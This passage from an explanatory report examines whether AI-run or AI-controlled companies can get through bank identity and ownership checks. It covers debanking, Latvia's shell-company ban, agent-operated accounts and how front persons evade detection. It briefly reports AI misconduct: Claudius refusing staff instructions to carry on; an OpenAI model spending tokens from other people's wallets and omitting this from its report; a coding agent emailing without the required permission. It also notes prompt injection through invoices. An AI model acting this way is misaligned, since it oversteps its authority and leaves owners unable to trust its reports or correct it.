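Bank staff also have to check what a customer tells them. NatWest's staff visited Fowler Oldfield's premises several times, kept no minutes, and mostly discussed credit and how to improve the relationship. The relationship manager recorded that a firm of solicitors was vetting the company's customers, but the solicitors later said they had no record of being asked to do this. The manager also recorded that the tax authority had visited seven times in seven months and found nothing wrong, but its officers had raised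 concerns on their visits. A telephone call to the solicitors might have exposed the first claim, but the tax authority would not have told the bank about its investigations. Neil's claim to be in charge would be harder to check than either.

There seems to be no published count of how many front persons bank reviews uncover. The NatWest case is only weak evidence, because the bank knew who Fowler Oldfield's directors were and the company was hiding the source of its cash. The bank never carried out a periodic review of the company. Specialist analysts took part in two event-driven reviews, in November 2013 and March 2016, and both reviews missed large differences between the customer file and the account activity. The first was prompted by new directors who had joined the company more than 15 months earlier.

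Officers from the tax authority's anti-money-laundering team did no better when they visited Fowler Oldfield in December 2015. They noted the "huge throughput of cash" and rated the company willing to comply. They then obtained two years of its bank statements and searched them for payments to businesses named in an intelligence report. They found none and considered the risk dealt with.

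## What does closing accounts do to shell companies and to honest firms?

A bank that can't work out who runs a company can close the account without settling the question. NatWest kept Fowler Oldfield's account open for more than four years while its staff disagreed about the explanations. It could have closed the account on much less evidence than it would have needed to prove a crime. Closure is therefore a second barrier, after the checks at opening. When banks refuse or close accounts, often without a full explanation, critics call it debanking.

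### Why banks close accounts by the class

Suppose a bank earns $r$ a year from an account and spends $c$ on checking and monitoring it. There is also a probability $p$ that the customer will draw the bank into a scandal that costs $F$ in fines and legal fees. The account is worth keeping if

$$r > c + pF.$$

Banks earn little from small companies. If a bank earns $300 a year from one and a proper investigation costs $400 in analyst time, the bank loses money on the customer even when $p$ is zero. It can save the $400 by closing every account of the same type without investigating. So a bank may sensibly close a whole class of accounts even if it believes nearly all the customers in it are honest.

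Findley and colleagues found that banks answering emails from would-be customers did not calculate this carefully. The model fits better when $F$ is large for the whole bank, for example when it risks losing its correspondent banks, the foreign banks through which it sends and receives international payments. Without them, a bank can't serve its honest customers properly, so no shell company's fees are worth the risk. Latvia's banks faced this threat in 2018.

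### Latvia's ban on shell companies

At the end of 2015, foreign customers held 53.4 percent of the money in Latvian banks, according to LSM's *Non-resident banking market shrinking substantially*. Many of these customers were shell companies. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, of having "institutionalized money laundering as a pillar of the bank's business practices". Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, responded on 26 April by voting 57 to 17 to ban banks from serving shell companies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Latvian Banking*. The ban also covered payment companies, electronic-money firms and investment brokers (Saeima 2018), so a shell that lost its bank account could not simply move to a Latvian fintech.

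The law firm bnt lists three features by which the law recognises a shell:

| Feature | What the bank looks for |
|---|---|
| No real business | No justifiable economic activity, and little or no economic value, unless the bank has proof to the contrary |
| No published accounts | The company's home country does not require it to disclose financial statements |
| No premises | The company has nowhere to do business in its home country |

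One feature was enough for a bank to presume that a company was a shell, but the ban was narrower. The Baltic Times' *The Latvian Banking Sector Has Got Rid of Undesirable Shell Companies* explains that banks had 60 days from 9 May 2018 to drop companies with both of the first two features. According to another law firm, Triniti, legislators considered these two the most typical signs of money laundering.

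Latvia's ban on shell companies would not have shut out Neil Garrity's company. A Latvian bank could have presumed it was a shell, because Ohio does not make private LLCs publish accounts. But the company sells software to 400 dental practices, and a bank that investigated would have found their payments. Latvia's test is whether a company does any business, so an AI-controlled company can pass it by trading.

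| Date | Measure | Share of all deposits |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | All foreign customers | 39.7% |
| May 2018 | All shell companies | 9.8% |
| May 2018 | Shells covered by the ban | Possibly under 4% |
| July 2018 | Shells covered by the ban | 0.03% |
| July 2018 | All foreign customers | 21% |
| June 2019 | All foreign customers | 21.3% |

The May estimates come from the Latvian regulator, as reported in The Baltic Times' *FCMC reports on progress of changes in Latvian banking sector*. By the July deadline, most of the remaining money was blocked and in the process of leaving. Shortly before the deadline, banned shells made up about 0.5 percent of customers, according to The Baltic Times (2018). Banks also dropped shells that the law allowed them to keep. In LSM's *Banks have ditched shell companies, says regulator*, the regulator's chairman said that banks had refused to keep working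 with more than 9,000 shells of all types, and that about €1.5 billion had left with such companies in the first half of the year.

Shell companies left Latvia's banks quickly, but the ban was only part of the reason. Banks had been shedding risky foreign customers since 2016. LSM reports that foreign companies' deposits fell by 31.7 percent, or €1.755 billion, in the first quarter of 2018. It attributes the fall mainly to the new rules, but parliament had not yet passed them when the quarter ended. The accusation against ABLV and the fear of losing correspondent banks probably had more effect at that stage.

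The quarterly fall is also larger than the €1.5 billion that left with shell companies over the whole half-year, so some of the companies that left may have had real businesses. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may count different things and ABLV's liquidation in 2018 distorts the totals. The regulator wanted companies with real businesses to leave too. The Baltic Times' *Deposits in Latvian banks shrink by EUR 1.2 billion in March* reports that the regulator's chairman told banks to keep foreign business to about 5 percent of the total at most and expected deposits to fall by €4 billion to €5 billion. Foreign deposits fell by about that much, from €8.1 billion in 2017 to €3.5 billion in June 2019, as the government reported in The Baltic Times' *Latvian government reports major effort to slash shell companies*.

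These totals show how much money left Latvian banks, but not where it went. Closing a company's account does not dissolve the company. Most of these shells were registered outside Latvia, where the ban had no force, so their owners could apply to a bank in another country. The email experiment found that some banks would have offered them an account without asking who they were. Some owners may instead have given up. Latvia's figures are therefore good evidence that a country can close its own banks to shell companies, but they are almost no help in estimating how many of those companies lost access to banking altogether.

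### British business accounts

Britain has no ban like Latvia's, and its banks close accounts under their own policies. The Treasury Committee's *New de-banking figures show more than 140,000 business accounts closed* (February 2024) reports that eight banks, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest, closed 141,620 accounts of small and medium-sized businesses in a year, about 2.7 percent of 5.3 million.

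The total overstates the harm to honest firms. The Independent's *More than 140,000 businesses debanked by major lenders over past year* reports that banks were also closing unused accounts, whose owners may hardly have noticed. Lloyds and NatWest said they closed the vast majority of accounts over concerns about financial crime and fraud. Asian Voice's *Bank accounts of more than 140,000 small businesses shut* (2024) reports that other customers had not supplied information the bank asked for. This may matter most for a company that no human runs. If nobody reads the post, the bank can close the account without suspecting an AI. An honest founder who is ill or has moved house can lose her account in the same way.

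Banks attributed at least 4,214 closures, or about 3 percent, to "risk appetite". UK Parliament's *Small businesses are facing ‘needlessly tougher’ circumstances* says the industry has no clear and consistent definition of the term. In practice it means the bank does not want that kind of customer, whatever the individual customer has done. The true share could be higher, because the committee found that banks gave catch-all reasons and that many did not formally record whether a firm's reputation had played a part. The committee asked the FCA to make banks report their closures and the reasons for them every quarter.

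Complaints give a rough idea of how often banks wrongly close accounts. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, received 666 complaints from businesses about closures in the year to March 2024, up from 367 the year before, according to Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?*. Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee publishes information from FOS showing increase in debanking complaints* (2024) reports that the service upheld 36 percent of closure complaints from all customers, compared with 27 percent or less in each of the three previous years. Complaints about closures involving financial crime or politically exposed persons had almost trebled since 2020/21.

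The 36 percent can't be applied to all 141,620 closures, because fewer than one in 200 led to a complaint and people with a strong case are more likely to complain. But a business owner who doesn't know why her bank dropped her will find it hard to argue her case. Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of closures to see how many of the companies were honest.

### What a bank may tell the customer

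Banks often say that financial crime rules stop them from explaining why they closed an account, as City AM's *More than 140,000 small business accounts were ‘debanked’ last year* (2024) reports. This is partly true, because American banks must keep their suspicious activity reports secret from customers, and a British bank employee who tips off the subject of a report can commit a crime. The secrecy is meant to avoid warning suspects and to protect the people who report them.

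But the secrecy covers less than banks have tended to claim. In September, FinCEN and the banking regulators said in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) that the facts behind a report are not confidential. A bank may discuss dates, amounts and parties with the customer, ask about the purpose of a payment, and say that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud. It may do so even if a sensible customer could guess from the facts that the bank has filed a report. The statement does not change the law or require banks to explain anything.

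A bank could therefore tell Neil in writing that it is closing the account because it could not establish who makes the company's decisions. It could also share the underlying facts with another bank, as long as it does not reveal a report. Sharing them would help the second barrier, since a company that loses one account could otherwise start again at another bank. But if the bank was mistaken about an honest firm, sharing would also spread that mistake to other banks.

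American federal law sets no general notice period for closing a business account, so the contract usually decides, and many contracts let the bank close the account at any time. Some states require banks to explain closures. In Britain, by contrast, a bank must normally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, for contracts made since 28 April 2026. It must also explain the decision specifically enough for the customer to understand it. There are exceptions if the bank suspects serious crime or if explaining would break the law. Accounts opened earlier keep the old terms, so most existing businesses have yet to benefit.

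If a bank explains why it closed an account, a founder whose company was mistaken for a shell can send invoices and a lease to show that the business is real. The same explanation also tells a front person what the next bank might ask. Regulators have decided that helping honest customers matters more in ordinary cases. This is probably right, because banks close many accounts and few of them are likely to belong to serious criminals.

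### The American dispute over debanking

In the United States, the argument over closing accounts has been more about politics than about shell companies. In *Executive Order 14331* (August 2025), President Trump accused banks of cutting off customers for their political or religious beliefs or their lawful trades, and regulators of encouraging it. The order calls this "politicized or unlawful debanking", and its definition includes restricting services because of a customer's trade if the bank disfavours that trade on political grounds. It requires banking decisions to rest on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It also told the Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans to small firms, to have its lenders find and reinstate clients they had wrongly dropped.

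The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then examined the nine largest. In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) listed nine sectors that banks had restricted between 2020 and 2023, among them Arctic oil drilling, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, adult entertainment and digital assets. One bank limited activities that were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". The OCC's list does not include shell companies. The restrictions on digital assets are the most relevant here, because banks often cited the risk of financial crime to justify them.

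The final report followed in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*, the OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. It found that banks had broad policies on reputation risk, the risk that serving a customer would make the bank look bad, but no clear standards for applying them. Banks also copied each other to avoid looking out of step. The restrictions may have fallen hardest on smaller businesses, since banks made exceptions for lucrative ones. Closure notices often gave little explanation, and the OCC concluded that the secrecy of suspicious activity reports did not fully explain this.

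The banks' own documents, some of them public, are strong evidence that such policies existed, but the evidence on their effects is much weaker. The OCC could not say how many customers had lost services, and it cautioned that the number of examples does not show how common a practice was at any bank. The OCC was also carrying out an order that had already declared the banks guilty. Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026) notes that the OCC did not claim the practices were necessarily unlawful.

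Regulators have mainly changed their own conduct. Since 9 June 2026, a rule from the OCC and the FDIC (2026) has barred the two agencies from criticising a bank over reputation risk. They also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's beliefs, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but politically disfavoured trade. The FDIC (2026) noted in its announcement that the rule places no obligations on banks. The Federal Reserve proposed similar limits on itself in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

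All nine banks adopted or revised policies on fair access, and many had already replaced bans on certain industries with extra checks after Florida and other states passed fair-access laws. The OCC doubts that these changes will do much, since few of the banks have set measurable standards. It is considering a further rule, and guidance on how banks should apply anti-money-laundering law to particular kinds of customer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in October that it would investigate whether the banks had broken consumer law.

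### Can a bank still refuse a company with no visible staff?

A bank can refuse a company because it has no employees, since that is neither a belief nor a trade, and the head of the OCC has said that banks need not serve everyone. Anti-money-laundering law also supports a refusal if the bank cannot form a reasonable belief about who its customer is. A company like Neil's is harder to refuse, because the bank has the right name and documents and only a vague sense that something is off. The bank has met its legal duty to identify the person in control, so closing the account would be a matter of judgement that would be hard to write down as an objective risk.

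A blanket rule against companies without employees would be objective and easier to write, but harder to defend, because it isn't individualized and would exclude thousands of consultants and shopkeepers who work alone. The OCC also warned that restrictions based on a bank's own limited expertise may raise concerns if they exclude small businesses as a category. A bank that refused all AI-run companies because it did not understand them could face that criticism. A bank that refused them because its managers disapprove of AI might meet the order's definition of debanking if the disapproval counted as political. No regulator appears to have ruled on either case.

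The new policy therefore pushes banks to question individual customers and record their answers. That should protect honest firms, but it also makes a hunch less useful, and a hunch may be all a bank can get from the account data described earlier about who controls a company. Regulators still let banks act on suspicion, but a cautious bank may keep an odd customer who pays its fees rather than defend a closure it cannot document.

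### A start-up that looks like a shell

Triniti adds offshore registration and assets of hidden origin to the usual signs of a shell company. An honest start-up operated by AI can look much like a shell company on paper.

| Feature | Why it worries a bank | Why an honest AI-operated start-up may have it |
|---|---|---|
| No premises | There is nothing to visit | The founder works at home and the agents run on rented servers |
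| No employees | Nobody can confirm that the company does anything | Agents do the work |
| Recent registration | There is no history to compare | Every start-up is new |
| Foreign owner | Identity is harder to verify, and money crosses borders | Founders abroad register companies in the country where they want to sell |
| No income | The company may have no real activity | The product is not finished |

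The founder's company looks most like a shell when she applies for her first account. She has no customers yet and can't prove she will get any. Under Latvia's test, a bank that required evidence of real business at that point would turn her away along with the shells. A few months later, her card payments, invoices and hosting bills would distinguish her company from a shell.

Those records do not separate an honest founder from a company that an AI controls. A founder in Nairobi might own an American LLC and direct her agents every day but have no office, staff or sales. Her company would have all five features in the table. Pruitt Scheduling, which has a salaried president and steady income, has few of them. A bank that closed accounts by counting features of shells would close hers and keep Pruitt's.

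## How far have AI agents got in opening company accounts?

Since April 2026, firms have offered accounts that an AI agent can apply for and then operate, and some let the agent register the company too. Where these firms describe their identity checks in any detail, a human passes them. Only ClawBank, an American firm that builds financial tools for AI agents, seems to claim more. It says its agent Manfred set up a company and got it a bank account by itself, but nobody outside the firm appears to have confirmed whose name is on the papers.

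### Meow's agents fill in the forms

The fintech Meow started in San Francisco in 2021 as a place for companies to invest spare cash. It has raised about $30 million and says it holds over $1 billion in assets, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026). It opened its accounts to agents in April 2026. On 28 May, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that agents could also form companies.

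Meow's own instructions have a person start the process, although The Next Web summed up the April launch as requiring no human to initiate any action. In his *Form Your LLC in Claude* (2026), published on Meow's website, Bryce Crawford connects Meow to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asks it to set him up with a company.

| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Human | Pastes one prompt into Claude, which reads Meow's instructions |
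| Choices | Human | Names the type of company, the state, the company's name and the beneficial owner |
| Identity check | Human | Gives Plaid a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie, by phone |
| Formation | Agent | Files with Delaware and receives a certificate |
| Tax number | Agent | Applies to the federal tax authority and waits |
| Account application | Agent | Submits the company's details, the owner's details and answers about the source of funds |
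| Compliance review | Partner bank | Clears the application or looks at it more closely |
| First use | Agent | Issues a card and sends an invoice |

Crawford capped the card at $5,000 a month, and the invoice went to a friend who had agreed in advance to receive it. His account is good evidence that the process has worked at least once, for an ordinary founder with a helpful customer, but weak evidence of how it works for anyone else. The launch posts for the two services do not include how many applications agents have submitted or how many the partner banks have refused, so an outsider can't tell how strict the review is.

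In this sequence, the human proves her identity, and the agent submits the statement that she owns the company. Arvanaghi writes that the application asks for expected monthly transaction volume, among other things, and that an agent can complete the form with data from the company's documents without anyone retyping it. Crawford's agent based its answers about the source of funds on what he told it. But if an AI that nobody directs applied in this way, it would write the forecast of transactions against which the bank later judges its payments. That forecast might well be accurate, so comparing the payments with it would not help the bank find the AI.

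Meow also requires the company's operating agreement, because it establishes who may open accounts for the company. Formation services generate the agreement automatically, so it records what the person setting up the company chose to put there, much like the ownership certificate.

Meow's *Which business banking tools let an AI agent onboard itself* says that an agent cannot skip the human step on any platform, because financial regulations require a human to complete the identity check. That overstates the American rule, which lets a bank verify an owner from databases alone. Meow and its partners chose to require the selfie, and Arvanaghi comes close to saying so when he writes that the step needs a human "by design, not by limitation". A competitor could design its process differently and might still comply.

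Crawford describes the partner bank's review as straightforward for companies with a clean profile. The bank may look more closely at owners spread across several countries, people whose earlier business banking raised concerns, and companies outside the usual software and services. Neil Garrity's company sells software to American dentists and has a clean history, so it would probably fit the usual pattern.

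### What the agent may spend

Once the bank has approved the account, Meow issues the agent a digital key that determines what it can do.

| Permission | What the agent can do | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See balances, past payments and statements | Nothing, since no money moves |
| Request to spend | Prepare transfers and card payments | Approves or rejects each one |
| Full autonomy | Make payments itself | Accepts the risk in advance |

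Agents start with the first two permissions. The customer can turn wires and ordinary bank transfers on or off, decide whether the agent may use a card, and cap spending per day and per payment (Crawford, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*). She can approve a payment inside Claude, by text message or through Telegram. Meow enforces these limits through the key, not through instructions to the model. An invoice may contain hidden text meant to redirect a payment (prompt injection), but an agent misled by it still lacks permission to send the money.

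These descriptions come from the company itself, and they do not always agree. In both launch posts, the company promises that the AI never sees the account and routing numbers. In Crawford's walkthrough, written ten days after the second post, the agent returns both numbers in the chat. The discrepancy may be trivial, but it is a reason not to rely on the marketing for exactly how the product works.

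Meow designed the limits to protect owners from their agents, but they are also a more reliable barrier than a passport check at opening against companies that drift out of human control. Suppose Joan had opened an account with the default settings and then died. Her agent could have gone on preparing payments, but with nobody to approve them, the hosting bill would have gone unpaid and the company would have stopped. This barrier disappears if the owner opts in to full autonomy, and Meow's description of that option mentions no further identity check afterwards.

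In June Meow went further and urged customers to give every working agent a company of its own. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, writes that the idea was "operationally insane" until forming a company took only fifteen minutes. Arvanaghi's reasons are that it keeps the books tidy and contains losses if one project goes wrong, which are also the usual reasons for having several companies. Still, a founder with thirty agents would own thirty small companies with no staff, and on paper she would resemble a professional nominee director. Meow could notice that she owned all thirty, but a bank that saw only one of them could not.

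Few rivals seem to offer the same service. Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* claims that Mercury, Brex and Rho, three other American fintechs for businesses, give agents no way to apply and expect a human to use their websites, though Meow has an obvious interest in that comparison. Some evidence suggests that agents do struggle with websites built for people. The Paypers' *SEON expands Know Your Agent tools for AI agents* reports that many firms treat a customer's agent as an attack because it runs from a data centre and clicks faster than a person. The claim comes from SEON, a fraud-prevention firm that sells a remedy. If SEON is right, software that blocks bots may currently turn away more agents than KYB does, including honest ones.

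### ClawBank and the company that Manfred formed

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank announced that the AI agent Manfred had obtained a company tax number, a bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Justice Conder, ClawBank's developer, said that to the firm's knowledge this was the first time an agent had "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation.

Each part of the claim would be easy for the right person to check.

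| ClawBank's claim | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The company exists | An entry in a state's company register |
| It has a tax number | The tax authority's letter |
| It has an insured bank account | The bank's name and a statement from it |
| No human started the process | A record of the instructions Manfred received |
| No human stands behind the company | The names on the tax form and in the bank's file |

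The story is less well supported than its wide coverage suggests. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, and La Nación both attribute it to the news site CoinDesk and repeat Conder's statements. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) also quotes him, and is dated almost three weeks before the event. None of the three names the bank, cites a state filing or identifies the person on the tax form. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), an enthusiastic blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, claims that no human signed the founding documents, but it doesn't identify the natural person on the tax form either.

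ClawBank also has a reason to want attention, because Zipp, a cryptocurrency news service, lists a token in the firm's name, and publicity can raise a token's price. The announcement may still be true. An agent that can fill in web forms could certainly fill in these, and Meow's agents have done much the same since the end of May.

The tax number is the easiest part to test against the rules. An applicant must name a "responsible party", someone who owns or controls the entity and manages its funds. According to *Responsible parties and nominees*, guidance from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, this must be a person, not an entity, unless the applicant is a government body. When the IRS introduced the requirement, it added that the person must hold a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. Manfred has neither, so if the IRS issued the number in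 the ordinary way, the form either named a human being or contained a false statement.

The human is most likely Conder. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026), a blog post, asserts that he signed as the company's legal guarantor. It gives no source, but the claim fits the rule. The post attributes Manfred's success to a loophole from 1819, when the Supreme Court treated a college's corporation as a legal person and, supposedly, nobody thought to exclude machines. But a corporation's legal personality doesn't affect who must be named on its tax form, and the IRS has settled that question.

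The rule also affects LoPucki's idea of companies that form other companies. Before the change, a company could use its own tax number to obtain one for another company. Now each new company needs an individual with a personal tax number, though presumably the same person can be named for several companies. The tax form has the same weakness as the bank's certificate, because the applicant decides whom to name.

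Much the same reasoning applies to the bank account. According to Zipp, ClawBank coordinates services that regulated firms provide and does not act as a financial intermediary itself. Some licensed bank must therefore hold Manfred's money and have recorded an individual who controls the company. The phrase "FDIC-insured" in the announcement refers to deposit insurance, which is not evidence of who owns the account.

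Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on 9 March that AI agents could not open bank accounts because they fail KYC checks. Rentier Digital presents Manfred's account, opened 53 days later, as showing that Armstrong's claim was out of date. He was right, though, if Conder or another person passed the KYC check for that account.

The remaining claim is that nobody told Manfred to do it. Conder made a comparable claim later in the year, when ClawBank and a partner, Shodai, announced that two agents with companies of their own had negotiated and signed a contract. He said it was not a scripted demonstration, but he had told the agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents chose how to do this and settled on a logo, but a human had set the goal. Conder also told an interviewer that Manfred was built to trade cryptocurrency and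 would get that ability soon, perhaps by the end of the month. He was still directing Manfred if he decided when it would acquire its main function.

On this evidence, Manfred's company is AI-operated. As Griffin says, what is new is that an agent went through the paperwork from start to finish. The company would be AI-controlled only if Conder could not change Manfred or switch it off, or had stopped trying.

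Governments have begun to respond to such companies in opposite ways. Conder works in Kent, Ohio, the state with the proposed ban on AI managers. Delaware's Secretary of State has co-written an article on a legal entity for AI agents (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez 2026, in *Fortune*).

### A loan to an agent

Bank of Bots, a US financial infrastructure company, offers what it calls bank accounts, credit lines and loans to AI agents, robots and drones. It announced the first loan that an AI agent had received and managed by itself. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the agent applied for the loan and signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key. It received the money in USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, in a wallet that it controls. The agent's human operator had already passed a KYC check.

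The check most like a bank's was the one on the operator, and it was an ordinary check on a person. The money never entered a conventional bank account, so the case is not evidence of whether a bank would accept an agent. The Paypers does not give the size of the loan or explain who owes the money if the agent fails to repay. If the operator owes it, the agent has in effect borrowed on her behalf.

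Bank of Bots scored the borrowing agent on its record of payments on public blockchains. The score was based on how much the agent had transacted, with how many counterparties, for how long, and whether it had repaid debts. None of these depends on who the operator is, so an agent with a good record might one day borrow on that record alone, if a lender were willing to skip checks on the operator.

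The company's argument for lending is that an agent stops when its prepaid funds run out, even with profitable work waiting. Credit lets an agent, like any young business, survive for a while without meeting Qu and colleagues' condition for being self-funding. It also gives the lender a financial interest in keeping the agent going.

Other services promise more with less evidence. ClawBot.cash advertises a real bank account for an agent in three steps and one minute, through unnamed partner banks, according to FeedBagel's *ClawBot.cash*. Nobody could review the company in a minute, so either software makes the whole decision or the advertisement leaves out a step.

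### Shops run by an AI

The companies so far exist mainly to hold an account, whereas an AI that runs a shop has suppliers, customers and complaints to deal with. The best-known case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small vending business in its offices. Workers ask for snacks or T-shirts, and Claudius finds suppliers, orders the goods and sells them. In a later phase it reported to an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash.

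BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* reports that Anthropic's staff monitor the messages Claudius sends out and can block them. After ten days without a sale, Claudius decided to close the business, then noticed that it was still being charged a $2 fee. It wrote to the FBI's cybercrime division to report an "automated cyber financial crime". The staff stopped the message and told Claudius to carry on, but it refused.

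The fee matters for KYB because the charges continued after Claudius declared the business closed, which suggests that the account did not depend on its decision. BGR does not report who opened the account or who paid the taxes. Anthropic ran the shop inside its own offices, so it needed no separate lease, and the simplest assumption is that Anthropic or its partner, the AI safety company Andon Labs, dealt with the account and the taxes. Anthropic says that in an earlier phase Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up. No bank or payment processor would have been involved in that mistake, because the account did not exist.

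Andon Labs has since opened its own stores with AI managers. As a company with human founders, it can sign leases, employ people and file tax returns, and presumably does. If so, a landlord or bank dealing with one of these stores is dealing with Andon Labs, and the AI manager would not need to pass a KYC check, just as the manager of a supermarket branch doesn't.

These shops are therefore good evidence about whether an AI can run a small business day to day, and the results are mixed. They provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could establish a business legally, because humans did that before the AI started.

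### Money taken without permission

An agent might also skip the account application and use somebody else's funds. On 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a cryptocurrency trading app. It had to deploy code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain whose tokens have no monetary value. Deployment requires a fee in those tokens, and nobody had given the model any.

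According to Digital Trends, which draws on OpenAI's incident report, the agent then tried to get free tokens and failed. It searched wallets that use publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses, and paid with the tokens in one that had enough. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was ethical and concluded that it was, because the phrases were public and the tokens worthless. It left this out when it reported the job as finished. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September, while reviewing the activity of older models.

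Nobody lost anything of value. The incident is not evidence about bank onboarding, because anyone who knows a wallet's recovery phrase can spend from it without passing an identity check. The model would have had to pass one to open a bank account in a false name. The AI Security Institute's test with a fabricated identity, described at the start, is more relevant, but it too used a simulated system rather than a real bank.

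The omission from the report matters more here than the tokens, because the owner of an AI-operated company depends on such reports to direct it. If an agent leaves out how it paid for something, the owner may believe she is directing the company while missing a decision she would have stopped. Rentier Digital's post describes a similar but milder case, in which a coding agent emailed the author's business partner although the author had told it to ask first, and he found out only when the partner replied.

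The same post reports that attackers stole $500,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet in April by compromising the software between an agent and its payment service. The attackers were people, and the agent was the victim's tool. Banks already know this kind of fraud well.

### What banks and regulators have said

Banks have said little in public about agents as applicants. Most of the discussion concerns agents that act for an existing customer. A contributor to American Banker imagines a consumer whose agent moves any balance over $2,000 into savings every day, and warns that such transfers could confuse fraud and money-laundering detection systems built around human habits. Consumer payment products tend to require a person's approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in December 2026, lets an agent complete purchases for some American subscribers, who approve each one. Sumsub, an identity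 verification company, sells a tool that can require proof that a live human is present when somebody opens an account, changes who controls it or makes a large payout (Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* (2026)).

No American regulator appears to have explained how a bank should treat an application that an agent submits. Under existing rules the company is the customer, but it is less clear who vouches for the ownership certificate. In Meow's process, the agent submits the answers and the owner proves her identity on a separate screen. If an answer about control turned out to be false, the bank would need to know whether the owner had read it.

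## How often would the checks stop a company controlled by an AI?

A bank that follows the rules would almost always turn away a company with no human on its papers, but seldom one whose signatory is a real person willing to lie. Nobody appears to have measured either rate. The closest evidence is about human criminals who hide behind other people. Most of it comes from schemes that investigators have uncovered, so it is better evidence of how front persons work than of how many go unnoticed.

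### The front person who knows

An informed front person has genuine documents, so she lies only about who controls the company. A reviewer's call tests that answer only indirectly, so how investigators have uncovered front persons in the past matters more.

FATF and the Egmont Group analysed 106 cases of hidden ownership and found nominee directors or shareholders in a large majority. They were most concerned about informal nominees, such as the owner's spouse, children, friends or business associates. An AI has no family, so it would have to pay or persuade strangers, who have less reason to stay loyal.

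The collection gives no detection rate because it leaves out undiscovered schemes. Most of its cases involved professional intermediaries such as lawyers, accountants and company formation firms, and about half of these intermediaries appeared to be complicit. Only four reported a suspicion as FATF's standards require. All four cases came from countries that regulate these professions to prevent money laundering, while 17 percent of the jurisdictions in a related FATF study did not regulate them at all. The people best placed to notice a front person therefore rarely reported one, although the cases date from 2018 or earlier and regulation may have improved since.

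In most of the collected cases, the human owner combined layers of companies and intermediaries with some direct control. Only a few owners had purely indirect control. Direct control presumably helps investigators, because an owner who signs documents or holds shares leaves a personal trace, which an AI could not do. Purely indirect control might be rare because it works badly, since the owner has to trust other people completely, or it might only seem rare because investigators seldom uncover it. The collected cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

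Computers cannot easily recover concealed ownership links. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) used leaked records of offshore companies, arranged as a network of companies, officers and addresses. Fewer than 5 percent of the links between officers and companies recorded beneficial ownership. The researchers hid those links and tested when the rest of the network was enough to recover them. For most owners it was not, because a typical owner has only one link in the network. The researchers recommend looking instead for nominee services, addresses where many companies register, and busy intermediaries, which all have many connections. If an AI controlled the company, there would be no ownership link to recover, so this advice would apply even more strongly.

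Denmark has had some success with such checks. Erhvervsministeriet's *20 selsskaber lukket med én kontrol*, a fact sheet from the Danish business ministry, describes a case from the summer of 2023. The company register's fraud model flagged a filing that would have made one person the new director and owner of a company. Soon after, other filings would have put the same person into the management of several more companies. The authority suspected a straw man and sent all further filings with that name to its staff, who rejected more than 60 over about two months. According to the fact sheet's title, this one check led to the closure of 20 companies.

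That is good evidence that an authority can catch a front person who signs repeatedly, but weak evidence that it would catch one who signs only once, because repetition exposed this one. The check also took place at a company register that covers every Danish company, while a bank usually sees only its own applicants. Neil Garrity, president of a single software company, would not have stood out at the register or at a bank.

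### The signatory who does not know

A signatory who doesn't know that an AI controls the company has no reason to hide who makes the decisions, so she will probably name the supposed founder when a bank asks. If the bank then asks to verify the founder, the AI has to invent a person and face the checks it avoided by hiring her.

A bank may never ask the local manager, and it cannot count on her to work out the truth herself. FATF and the Egmont Group found that legal professionals in particular were sometimes unwitting or negligent. Where a scheme used several lawyers or several accountants, most of them did not know what they were part of, perhaps because the criminals gave each one only a small part of the work to avoid suspicion. If trained lawyers missed a scheme's purpose, a local manager who receives polite and sensible messages could easily miss it too.

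A nominee director's ignorance can also be a selling point. ICIJ found people with little apparent business background lending their names as directors for as little as $90. One offshore services firm in Panama promised that its nominee directors would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation". Such a director knows that she is a front but not for whom, so she falls between the first two cases. A bank could more easily discover that she knows nothing about the company than discover who or what controls it.

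### False identities

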